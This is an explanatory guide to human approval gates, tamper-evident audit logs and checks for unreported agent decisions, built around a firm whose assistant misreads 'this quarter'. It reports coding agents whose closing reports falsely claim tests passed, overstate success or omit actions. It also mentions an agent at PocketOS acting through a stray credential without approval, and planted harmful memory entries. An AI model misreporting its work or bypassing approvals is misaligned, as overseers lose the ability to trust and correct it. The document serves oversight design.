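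*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents build and run scientific computations on shared computers. The paper distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At *assist*, the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At *approve*, the agent makes the changes but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At *autopilot*, it needs no confirmation.

The default, *approve*, lets the agent read files and edit inside the user's project folders without confirmation. The agent always needs confirmation to write anywhere else, because it could otherwise change the settings that contain its own permissions. It also needs confirmation each time it submits a computation to the shared machines, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

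In one case, two attempts to reconstruct the first image of a black hole failed because three of the four software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, and the user approved the rebuild. The third attempt completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure, with only two prompts from the user. Asking the user for approval evidently didn't slow the work much, although the system's developers chose this case.

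Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any of the remaining confirmations to *autopilot*, because they first want evidence that the agent can reliably carry out that kind of action without correction. After a failed computation has run again, their system prompts the user to say whether the agent's suggestion fixed it, but they had no answers to analyse when they wrote the paper. The firm could apply the same standard to merges with matching names, and stop asking for approval once the owner has approved several hundred without a correction. It would need a separate record for letters, because success with merges isn't evidence that the agent handles letters reliably.

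### When something other than the approved change runs

The effect of an approved instruction can change before it is carried out, even if its wording doesn't. Suppose the owner approves "send the renewal template to everyone whose contract ends between 1 October and 31 December". Before the letters go out, one colleague edits the template and another adds three contracts that end in that period to the database. The customers then receive a different text, and three of them weren't on the list the owner saw.

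This happens often in software. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studied 20 public projects in which someone might approve a single file, such as the script for releasing a new version. When the script runs, it reads other files that determine what it does. Of 542 saved changes to any of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All were ordinary development with no attacker involved. One project supplied 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

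The usual protection is a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. The system stores the digest at approval and checks that it still matches before running anything. Hossen calculates that an approval covering every file the run reads would have needed renewing after about one in ten saved changes. Listing those files is the difficult part. When he asked two coding agents to produce such digests, they computed 61 of 62 correctly. But two of the records for one cloud deployment omitted every file that described the cloud system, and nothing in the records showed that these files were missing.

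Hossen therefore recommends taking the list from the tool that will do the work. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud systems from text files, can save a plan that contains the configuration behind it, and then carry out the planned operations when someone applies that plan. The firm can do the equivalent by approving 180 finished texts with 180 addresses, instead of a template and a search. *Subjects, Not Authors* adds that an approval should expire quickly, work only once and come from a service that no agent can contact.

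Conditions attached to an approval can also get lost. The engineer in *Who Approved This?* approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure, and the platform treated both as approved. If the owner wants customers in a dispute removed before the letters go out, it is safer to reject the batch and wait for a corrected one.

None of these precautions help if the agent can access a credential for the final action, as it could at PocketOS, because it can then take that action without approval.

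### Guarded Commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that addresses both the mismatch between approved and executed content and the agent's access to credentials. A small program called the commit adapter holds the only credential for an irreversible action, such as publishing an article or merging code. It acts only when it finds a valid approval in a ledger, a record where the system can add entries but doesn't change existing ones.

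Before the work starts, the system fixes a plan of the possible steps and the approvals that each route through them requires. It also fixes the version of the firm's approval policy and the state of the ledger. When someone approves, the ledger stores the evidence they saw, their identity and a digest of the approved content. The adapter then makes four checks:

1. **The run passed through the right approval.** The system, never the model, supplies the record of the steps taken. If letters to customers in a dispute need a lawyer's approval, the owner's approval of ordinary letters doesn't cover them.
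2. **The approval used the policy and ledger fixed at the start.** A change of policy halfway through can't slip in.
3. **The content matches.** If the reviewer edited it, the ledger holds digests of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
4. **Any shortcut is valid.** The system may reuse an earlier decision if the policy and the relevant context are identical and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. It may also apply a rule that replaces review, provided that the rule's own checks pass. Either way, it writes a new entry.

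If a check fails, the adapter does not act. If the outside service fails after an approval, the adapter tries again with a key derived from the ledger entry, so a service that recognises the key won't send the same letter twice.

The deployer has to keep the credential away from the agent, a condition the paper calls credential confinement. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials. They suggest giving the adapter a short-lived token for one specific action, blocking the agent's network access to the service, or running the agent's tools in a sandbox without the credential.

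The researchers tested the check on approval routes with 999 artificial plans, some of which lacked an approval, had the wrong kind or covered only some of the routes. The check accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one, which shows that it works on the faults they planned for. They didn't test whether a real agent could get around the adapter.

They also reconstructed ledger entries from 271,035 recorded human reviews to see how many of those reviews the system could have skipped, and how often the person's decision differed from the one the shortcut would have produced.

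| Reviews | Number | Skipped by reusing decisions | Skipped by reuse and rules | Person had decided differently, of all skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% | about 38% |

The rule for code skipped changes that affected only documentation, which people had rarely objected to. The rule for translations skipped short passages from low-risk sources if they passed checks of terminology and structure. The translation rule failed badly, since people had made a different decision in about 63% of the cases it skipped. The cause was easy to find because each ledger entry named the rule. Many of the disagreements may be matters of style, but a keyword search could classify only 14% of them, mostly as smoother wording or a different word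 order.

Reuse alone also did poorly for translations. The system skipped 16.79% of reviews, and people had decided differently in about 32% of those, or 5.35% of all reviews. The source text, languages and policy were identical each time, but the surrounding article could differ. Similarly, the owner's approval of a letter to one customer doesn't show that the same wording suits another.

Bindschaedler and colleagues haven't compared their design with an approval system in actual use, and the public data contained no proof that the reviewers had authority. The design also can't ensure that a decision is correct. If the owner approves 180 letters for the wrong quarter, the adapter will find a valid approval and send them.

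### Changes to the agent's memory

Some agents store facts for later sessions. If the assistant wrongly stores that the firm uses calendar quarters, it will repeat the mistake in later sessions without making the decision again. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) presents a shared format for such memories, with an optional approval step for adding, deleting or merging them.

A proposed memory goes into the database with a marker, and the agent can't retrieve it while the marker is there. The reviewer sees how the proposal differs from what the agent already remembers, then approves it, rejects it or combines it with an existing entry. For example, the reviewer might see "quarters are calendar quarters" next to an older entry giving 31 January as the end of the financial year, and notice the conflict. In Munirathinam's tests, the approval step worked with all five storage systems.

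Approving memories beforehand is easier than cleaning them up later. When Munirathinam planted 30 harmful entries in a memory, no automatic method could remove an instruction hidden inside an otherwise true fact without deleting the fact too.

By default, the approval step doesn't cover the expiry of old memories, so a correct rule about quarters could disappear without review. The approval page has no login unless the deployer sets one up, and an agent able to reach the page might approve its own memories. An optional setting also skips the approval request after the reviewer has made the same decision several times. That seems reasonable for facts such as a customer's preferred language, but riskier for rules that affect every mailing.

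### What the owner has to see

The larger firm's owner now has 180 drafts to approve. The diff is a simple list of 180 new letters, each with a name, an address and an end date between October and December. Every draft may be flawless, but the diff leaves out the customers whose contracts end in January, because nothing about them has changed.

A diff compares the present state with the proposed one, so it can't show a state that the agent never proposed, such as the letters it would have written for the financial quarter. Research on software changes treats unchosen options as a separate kind of information. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) lists "alternatives" among the reasons behind a change, meaning options that developers discussed but left out of the final code.

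The approval screen therefore needs a second comparison, between the proposal and its main alternative:

```
Renewal letters: 180 drafts, none sent

Contract ends   Customers   Letters   Financial quarter
October             59         59     previous
November            64         64     current
December            57         57     current
January             51          0     current

"This quarter" read as   1 Oct to 31 Dec
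Basis                    common usage, company calendar not opened
Other reading            1 Nov to 31 Jan
                         adds 51 letters, drops 59
Not checked              disputes with the firm
If approved              sends these 180 texts to these 180
                         addresses, once, with no way to undo it

[Approve]   [Change the dates]   [Reject]
```

The lines about the other reading depend on the agent noticing that there was one, but the system can build the table from the contract dates and the company calendar. As long as the deployer has told the system to include the months of the current financial quarter even when they contain no letters, the zero for January will stand out even if the agent never considered the other reading.

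This works because the firm already knows that quarters cause trouble. The database has no field for customers in a dispute, so the system can't count them and can only report that nobody checked.

If the owner changes the dates, the assistant drops the 59 letters for October and drafts 51 for January. The new batch of 172 needs its own approval, since the owner hasn't seen the new letters. The record should also show that the owner replaced the assistant's decision.

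## Building the audit log

An audit log should let someone who wasn't involved in a decision work out what happened without asking anyone who was. Suppose the larger firm's owner approves the corrected batch and 172 letters go out. Eight months later, a customer whose contract ended in October complains that they never received a renewal letter. The owner no longer remembers why the mailing left out October, and the accountant handling the complaint has never used the assistant.

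| What the stranger needs to know | What the firm's log should show |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Drafted 180 letters, replaced them with 172 and sent those |
| On whose authority? | The owner's instruction, then the owner's approval of those 172 texts |
| From what information? | The contract database, without the company calendar |
| Under which rule? | No letter goes out before a person approves it |
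| Which choices were the agent's own? | Reading "this quarter" as October to December, which the owner then changed |

Public documents about AI agents describe what the agents do much more clearly than who authorised it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts (46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as manuals and governance frameworks) and recorded what a reader could clearly identify in each. The agent's tools were clear in 40 and its traces in 37. The limits of its authority were clear in 17, the point at which someone could stop a consequential action in 6, and a way to undo an action in 2. These counts don't show that the systems lack such controls, because only one person coded the documents and someone writing about what an agent can do has little reason to describe approvals.

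Actual records seem to have the same weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an earlier study that ran an automatic rule checker on records of agent runs. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so the checker couldn't apply rules about the order of events, such as "approval before payment", and could only flag risky kinds of action.

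### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a log must contain before anyone can reach a defensible verdict about an agent's action. They write the verdict as five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here *s* is the action, *c* is the context in which it happened, *ν* is whether it complied with a stated policy, *r* is who or what was responsible, and *σ* is how well the record is protected against tampering. Each part needs its own evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability:

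| Dimension | What the log needs | A log that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Every relevant action, in enough detail to reconstruct it | Lists a database query without its search terms |
| Lifecycle coverage | Every phase of the run, including retries and approvals | Shows an email going out, but not that a check had blocked an earlier version |
| Policy checkability | The fields that each rule depends on | Has no field for approvals |
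| Responsibility attribution | The whole chain from the user to the tool | Names the agent that made a call, but not the one that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against unnoticed changes | Sits in a database that anyone with access can edit |

Checking a log against a rule can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or be inconclusive. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the check is always inconclusive, however many events the log contains. A deployer should therefore list its rules before designing the log, and check that the log will record the fields each rule needs.

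They also group mechanisms into three classes by when each operates. Before deployment, a scan of the code and settings can *detect* missing logging, but it can't show what the agent will do. During a run, software that intercepts tool calls can *enforce* rules and log each call, though it misses anything that bypasses it. Afterwards, an investigator can *recover* what happened from the surviving evidence, but can't fill in a field that nobody captured.

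The evidence for detection is indirect. A scanner reported 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings are security weaknesses rather than gaps in logs, and several of the projects are research code, so the count is weak evidence about the logs of commercial products.

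The evidence for enforcement is better. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call and writes a signed log entry, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the added delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

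Recovery is the weakest of the three. One method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. When several agents had contributed, it attributed 82–87% of tokens (the small units of text that models produce) to the right agent. In a harder test that stripped out every agent identifier, the share attributed correctly fell to 21.5–24.5%. The method also can't check whether an action followed a rule, so it can't replace a log.

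A log could meet all five conditions and still not reveal the misread quarter. Nian and colleagues deal with rules that a machine can check. The choice of quarter broke none of them, so the log needs a separate place to record such choices.

### Separate entries for actions and decisions

An action entry describes one tool call, and the harness can fill it in from the call itself. A decision entry describes a choice that may affect hundreds of calls, as the choice of quarter affected 180 drafts. Approvals also need their own entries. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording approvals and waivers as events alongside the technical ones. They give the example of a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from a chatbot. The bank has to know which model version and settings were live and who approved them, but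 that information is often scattered across configuration files and email threads.

The larger firm's log could use four kinds of entry:

```
Every entry      number, time, run, who wrote it, hash

Start of run     instruction and who gave it
                 versions of model, harness, rules and sources

Action           tool, exact arguments, result
                 credential used
                 rule checked, and its outcome
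                 approval relied on, or "none required"

Decision         question, option taken, alternatives
                 basis, sources opened, sources not opened
                 effect, and whether anyone can undo it
                 who raised it, actions that depend on it

Review           entry or batch reviewed, reviewer
                 exactly what the reviewer saw
                 approved, rejected or replaced, and why
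```

Separate fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, planted failures in simulated runs and then looked for them. A text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the matching field in their structured log returned only the relevant one. An accountant who has to read 79 entries to find one may well give up. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, so a real investigation would probably be messier.

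The complete record for the choice of quarter would look like this:

```
number           3
time             2026-11-16 09:42:07 UTC
run              customer list and renewal letters
type             decision
written by       harness (* = the agent's own statement)

instruction      entry 1, from the owner: "write to everyone
                 whose contract lapses this quarter"
question         Which dates does "this quarter" cover?
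option taken     1 Oct to 31 Dec 2026, calendar quarter
alternatives   * 1 Nov 2026 to 31 Jan 2027, financial quarter
basis          * common usage
sources opened   contract database (entry 2)
not opened       company calendar
rule             none covers this choice
asked the owner  no
effect           180 customers get a letter; the alternative
                 would add 51 and drop 59
can be undone    yes, until the letters go out
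raised by        harness: dates in a search that do not
                 appear in the instruction
used in          entry 4, drafting of letters
```

The "raised by" line shows that the harness, not the agent, flagged this decision. The harness compares the dates in each search with the instruction. If the instruction doesn't contain them, it opens a decision entry and prompts the agent for the basis of the decision and the alternatives. This check catches only choices of dates, so the firm needs a similar rule for every other kind of gap it already knows about.

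The asterisks separate what the harness recorded from what the agent claimed. The harness can verify that the agent never opened the company calendar, but not that "common usage" was the real reason, since a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

When the owner changes the dates, the system leaves entry 3 unchanged and adds a review entry. The review entry records the owner's name, a reference to entry 3, the new dates and the version of the approval screen the owner saw. The accountant can then see both the assistant's choice and the correction.

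A list of opened sources may not be enough to show what information an agent used for a decision, because summaries of long sessions can lose what the agent has read. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. They recommend that the harness record which constraints each summary kept and lost, with a pointer to the full text.

### An IETF draft and the FINOS tiers

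*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format. Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Each log entry has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and whether the system wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The seven action types include tool calls, decisions, delegation to another agent and escalation to a person.

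The second version of the draft added the timing field after people who had built systems on the first version pointed out a gap. If a log records a blocked payment only afterwards, it doesn't prove that a check came before the payment. The draft requires an entry before the action whenever the decision is to deny or escalate. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it requires an entry before every outside change and expects another after it.

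Sharif's format is weaker on the content of decisions. The only detail a decision entry must include is the decision's category, such as "classify" or "approve". The agent's reasoning appears as a hash, and the optional field for alternatives holds only their number. For the quarter, the accountant might learn that the assistant had considered two alternatives but not what they were. The two dates in the search would also appear only as a hash, because the draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log to protect privacy. A firm that wants readable records has to keep them in a second system and link them to the log.

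FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, starts from how much a firm should record. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* sets out four tiers:

- **Tier 0** keeps almost nothing beyond basic security events and a document explaining why. It suits low-stakes work that people review anyway, where a leaked log could do more harm than a missing one.
- **Tier 1** records data, prompts, tool calls and outcomes, so that someone can reproduce what happened without knowing why.
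- **Tier 2** has the agent write down its reasoning before each tool call, with alternatives where feasible. FINOS recommends it for decisions that affect customers.
- **Tier 3** adds full context, protection against tampering and live monitoring, for high-risk or fully autonomous systems.

Firms can't fully reach Tier 3 with models whose providers hide part of the reasoning, and FINOS advises them to document that limit. The renewal letters would fall under Tier 2, but the firm doesn't need the agent to write out its reasoning before every database lookup. It can ask for a decision entry only where the choice affects customers.

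Agno's toolkit for building agents already includes a *Decision Log*, which stores the decision, the reasoning, the alternatives, a confidence score and the outcome in plain words. The agent logs only the decisions it considers significant, so it would have skipped its interpretation of "this quarter". Agno also adds recent decisions to the agent's prompt. If a wrong interpretation does get logged, the agent may treat it as a precedent.

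| Format | Who writes the entries | Alternatives | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | The agent or, preferably, a separate component | Their number only | Hash chain, optional signatures |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | None | Hash chain, with fingerprints published elsewhere |
| Agno | The agent, when it sees fit | In words | None described |
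| FINOS, Tier 2 | Not specified | In words, where feasible | Added in Tier 3 |

Neither the IETF draft nor the FINOS page is a binding standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF listed the first version, which Sharif submitted in March 2026, as an individual document that no IETF group had taken up. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it. Competing proposals include another IETF draft, which describes an architecture that links a user's intent to the delegation, authorisation and execution that follow. FINOS publishes its tiers as voluntary guidance in an open framework and doesn't label the page as a draft or a final version.

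### How hash chaining reveals a change

A hash function produces the same kind of digest that ties an approval to its exact content. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

*H* is the hash function, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the text of entry *i*, and the two bars mean that the system joins the two pieces before hashing them. The first entry uses a fixed starting value for *h*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose a shortened log of the firm's run has five entries:

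1. The owner gives the instruction.
2. The agent looks up when each contract ends.
3. The agent reads "this quarter" as October to December, on the basis of common usage.
4. The agent drafts 180 letters.
5. The owner changes the dates to November to January.

To hide the guess, the consultant who set up the assistant changes the basis in entry 3 from "common usage" to "owner's instruction". To check the log, the accountant's software recalculates each hash from the entry and the stored hash before it, then compares the result with the hash stored beside the entry. It also compares the final hash, *h*<sub>5</sub>, with a copy that someone else holds.

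| What the consultant changes | Entries 1 and 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 | Outside copy of *h*<sub>5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 only | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Matches |
| Entry 3 and *h*<sub>3</sub> | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Matches |
| Entry 3, *h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>5</sub> | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Differs** |

In the first case, the new text no longer produces *h*<sub>3</sub>. Replacing *h*<sub>3</sub> only moves the failure to entry 4, whose hash depended on the old value. If the consultant recalculates every hash from entry 3 onwards, the log is consistent again and only the outside copy reveals the change. Recalculating them takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret.

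Digital signatures make this harder, because the consultant would also need the signing key. The key therefore has to belong to someone other than the people and software the log describes. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, the log's operator signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested several layers of protection by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. One layer was a hash chain, in which each entry stores the hash of the one before it. The chain alone caught 90% of edits and deletions and every change of order. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry held that event's hash. Grouping the events into batches of 100 and storing the hashes for each batch closed this gap. Neither layer could detect whether different people had been shown different, internally consistent versions of the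 log. To detect this, the researchers had to publish a digest of each batch where nobody could replace it.

### What a hash chain can't detect

A chain protects only the entries it contains. If an agent acts through a route that the recorder doesn't watch, the log has no entry for that action and no gap in its numbering. An agent that found a stray credential, as the one at PocketOS did, could delete a database and leave the chain intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's guarantees. The best remedy is to compare the log with records that other systems keep for their own purposes. If the email provider's records include 173 sent letters and the log has 172, one letter was sent without being logged.

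The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If the assistant writes "owner confirmed the calendar quarter", the hash shows that nobody changed that sentence afterwards, but not that the owner confirmed anything. This is the main reason to have the harness write the log. Shah and Kathrotia have it write every entry because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and they keep the log in a store that the agent can't modify. They admit that an agent could still use an unlogged channel and that an attacker could flood the log with events.

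Cutting off the end of the log leaves no trace in the chain either. If the consultant deletes entries 4 and 5, entries 1 to 3 still pass every check. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing entry that gives the number of records, but that entry can be missing because of a crash as well as a deletion. A copy of *h*<sub>5</sub> kept outside the log would show that entries were removed, since no log of three entries can produce it.

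For a simple outside copy, the harness could email the latest hash at the end of each day to the firm's accountant, whose mailbox nobody at the firm can edit. Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries made since the last copy, so the harness should also email the hash whenever a run sends letters.

Two companies in a dispute may not agree on whose copy to trust, so Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their digests on a public blockchain. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks, with one digest for every 100 events. A timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler, they add, for parties who agree on one in advance. They say storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, so the small firm doesn't need a blockchain.

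### Storage and delay

Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. If an assistant produced a thousand events every day, a year's log would take about 190 megabytes, less than many phone videos. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for an entry with optional fields. For an agent that writes 10,000 entries a day, that comes to between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression.

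Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for the plain log. Aegis took 8.3 milliseconds, but it also checks each call against policy and sends a request over the network. One event in a hundred closed a batch, which took up to about 30 milliseconds because the system had to sign a digest, but it can do that in the background. Sharif estimates that an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to request one per batch.

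These measurements come mostly from simulated events on a single computer. Even if real logs were ten times larger and slower, hashing would be too small a burden to justify going without a log. Storing the contents and generating the explanations cost more. The texts of 172 letters take more space than their hashes, and when a model writes out its reasoning before every tool call, the operator pays for each word. FINOS warns that this raises costs significantly but gives no figures.

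### Who may read the log, and for how long

A detailed log can also do harm. The firm's log would show which customers are in a dispute, who is leaving and perhaps what the owner said about them. Privacy concerns were clear in only nine of the documents that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed. They point out that more detailed traces can increase the surveillance of workers and customers without helping anyone get a mistake corrected.

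They suggest giving each reader a different view of the same record and linking the views with a shared identifier. A developer may need every tool call and error message. The owner needs to see the decisions and what can still be changed. The customer who complained needs only the entry about them, the name of the responsible firm and a way to ask for a correction. Without the shared identifier, the customer's explanation could come to differ from the log.

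Encryption can enforce such limits. Bindschaedler and colleagues store each event's contents outside the chain and encrypt them with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can still check that those events belong to the chain. The protection depends on cooperation, because the system derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, and a court that obtains that key can read the whole batch.

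No one should be able to change the log of their own work. Sharif recommends keeping a searchable copy for everyday use and a second copy, run by someone other than the agent's operator, that accepts new entries but no changes. Comparing the two every hour or day would show whether anyone has altered the searchable copy. In a small firm, the accountant or an outside IT provider could hold the second copy.

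Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one, but EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted entry with a tombstone. It keeps the old number, time and links, records the reason for the deletion and stores the hash of the original, so the next link can still be checked against that hash. The consultant could also use a tombstone to hide an inconvenient entry by presenting the deletion as a privacy request. The firm should therefore require a second person to approve each tombstone and keep the request that led to it.

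Replacing identifiers with hashes protects them less than it seems to, because someone who has a list of customers' email addresses can hash each one and see which matches. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original, but this attack doesn't require reversing it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers, which also depend on a secret, so a list of addresses is not enough. Another way to erase an entry's contents while keeping the chain intact is to destroy an encryption key. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the deployer must also destroy or replace the batch key, and they don't claim that this satisfies the law everywhere.

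Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least six months for ordinary systems and 12 for high-risk ones. Six months would be too short for the larger firm, which received the complaint after eight months. It might keep decision and review entries for two years, since a mistake about one renewal may not be noticed until the next. It could delete the texts of the letters sooner, as long as it keeps the hashes and the list of recipients.

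### The EU's record-keeping duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. The firm's renewal letters probably don't count as high-risk, but an agent that sorts job applications could. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and the deployer's own monitoring. For remote biometric identification, the log must also include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

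Articles 19 and 26 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original Act, set how long providers, who develop the system, and deployers, who use it, must keep logs. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Sharif's draft attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, which doesn't specify a retention period. Article 26, which covers deployers, also requires them to monitor how the system operates. A deployer should therefore make sure that its contract gives it access to the logs, since its duty to keep them covers only those it controls.

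The Act doesn't require hash chains, signatures or written reasoning. FINOS considers its Tier 3 sufficient for Article 12 and its Tiers 0 and 1 insufficient for high-risk systems. This is a cautious reading, because the article mentions events, not explanations. FINOS's stronger argument, based on purpose, is that a log only the operator can produce and vouch for may satisfy the wording of the law but gives an outside authority little to verify.

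These duties do not apply yet. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them. Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

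## Finding the decisions an agent did not report

The larger firm's harness recorded the choice of quarter because someone had written a rule about dates. Agents also make choices that no rule covers, and the deployer has to find those after the run. The agent's closing message is weak evidence of these choices because it may leave one out, misstate what the agent did or give a reason that the model made up afterwards.

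### What closing messages leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared closing messages with logs from 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. A language model split each message into separate claims, such as "edited the config file". Fixed rules and the model then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, which gives a rate of omission:

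$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by a claim}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

The average omission rate was 90.6% across the 5,115 sessions with both records, so the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. This mostly shows that closing messages are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, even if the claim is "updated all 30 files", so omission in a session with those medians can't fall below 93%. Many of the omitted actions are routine, such as opening a file, and few readers would want a list of them.

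In a second test, a model saw only the closing message and tried to list the kinds of action behind it. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log. This measure also penalises short messages. Scores were no lower when the agent had departed from its plan, and omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A reader therefore can't tell from a message's level of detail whether the work went well.

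More importantly for reviewers, the study found that agents abandoned, on average, 28% of the steps they had said they would take. When they followed their plan, the closing message tended to match the log. The further they departed from it, the more the message resembled the abandoned plan instead (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, because it sorts a handful of claims into six kinds of action, and it can't show why this happens. Still, a closing message that matches the plan an owner approved isn't proof that the agent carried it out.

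### Claims that the log does not support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims, but their automatic check failed. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged that the log supported 67%, while a person judged that it supported 36%. In one message, the agent said that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. In another, the agent reported a new pull request, but the log contained no command that would create one.

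For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and kept 435 reports. One researcher checked the claims in the reports against the earlier record, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond it. This fits the complaints about false reporting in Mittal and colleagues' Reddit posts.

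Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user found out by restarting the server. Sorting out such a problem took the user an average of 4.3 more turns.

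Asking the agent to confirm its work may only produce another claim. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, but the user then hit an error caused by a missing database column.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with little time should check the claims of success first.

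An agent's stated reasons, such as the assistant's "common usage", are harder to check than its actions because the log has no entry to compare them with. Asking a model about its general habits doesn't help much. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behaviour had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04), and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Evidence from 2026 suggests a model's visible reasoning can help a reviewer find a decision, but is not a complete or reliable account of how the model made it.

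A deployer has four practical ways to look for unreported decisions: compare the instruction with the final changes, have a second model read the trace, run the task several times, or require a separate report of assumptions and departures.

### Comparing the instruction with the changes

The reviewer lists what changed and looks for the words in the instruction that called for each change. For the small firm's original run, the list is short:

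| What happened | Words that called for it | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 23 pairs of records merged | "Clean up the customer list" | The agent decided what "clean up" covers |
| Older records deleted | None | The agent decided to delete them |
| 39 letters delivered, for contracts ending October to December | "This quarter" | The agent supplied the dates |
| Two letters failed | None | The closing message left this out |

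Comparing the system's state before and after the agent's work takes a few minutes for a small task, if the system kept a copy of the earlier state. It becomes slow when an agent changes hundreds of files. A diff also misses choices that changed nothing and anything the agent did and then reversed.

A script can do part of the comparison. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used counts and fixed lists of phrases to compare agents' final messages with their command logs. It looked for claims that tests had passed when none had run, destructive commands left out of the message, and edits with almost no explanation. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 configurations never did.

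Such a check uses almost no resources, so a deployer can apply it to every run. The firm's version could flag any merge, deletion or failed delivery that is missing from the closing message, but it would miss other kinds of omission.

### Having a second model read the trace

A second model, often called a monitor, can look for choices that no fixed check covers. It should cite the log entry for each choice it finds, so that the harness can confirm the entry exists and the reviewer can go straight to it.

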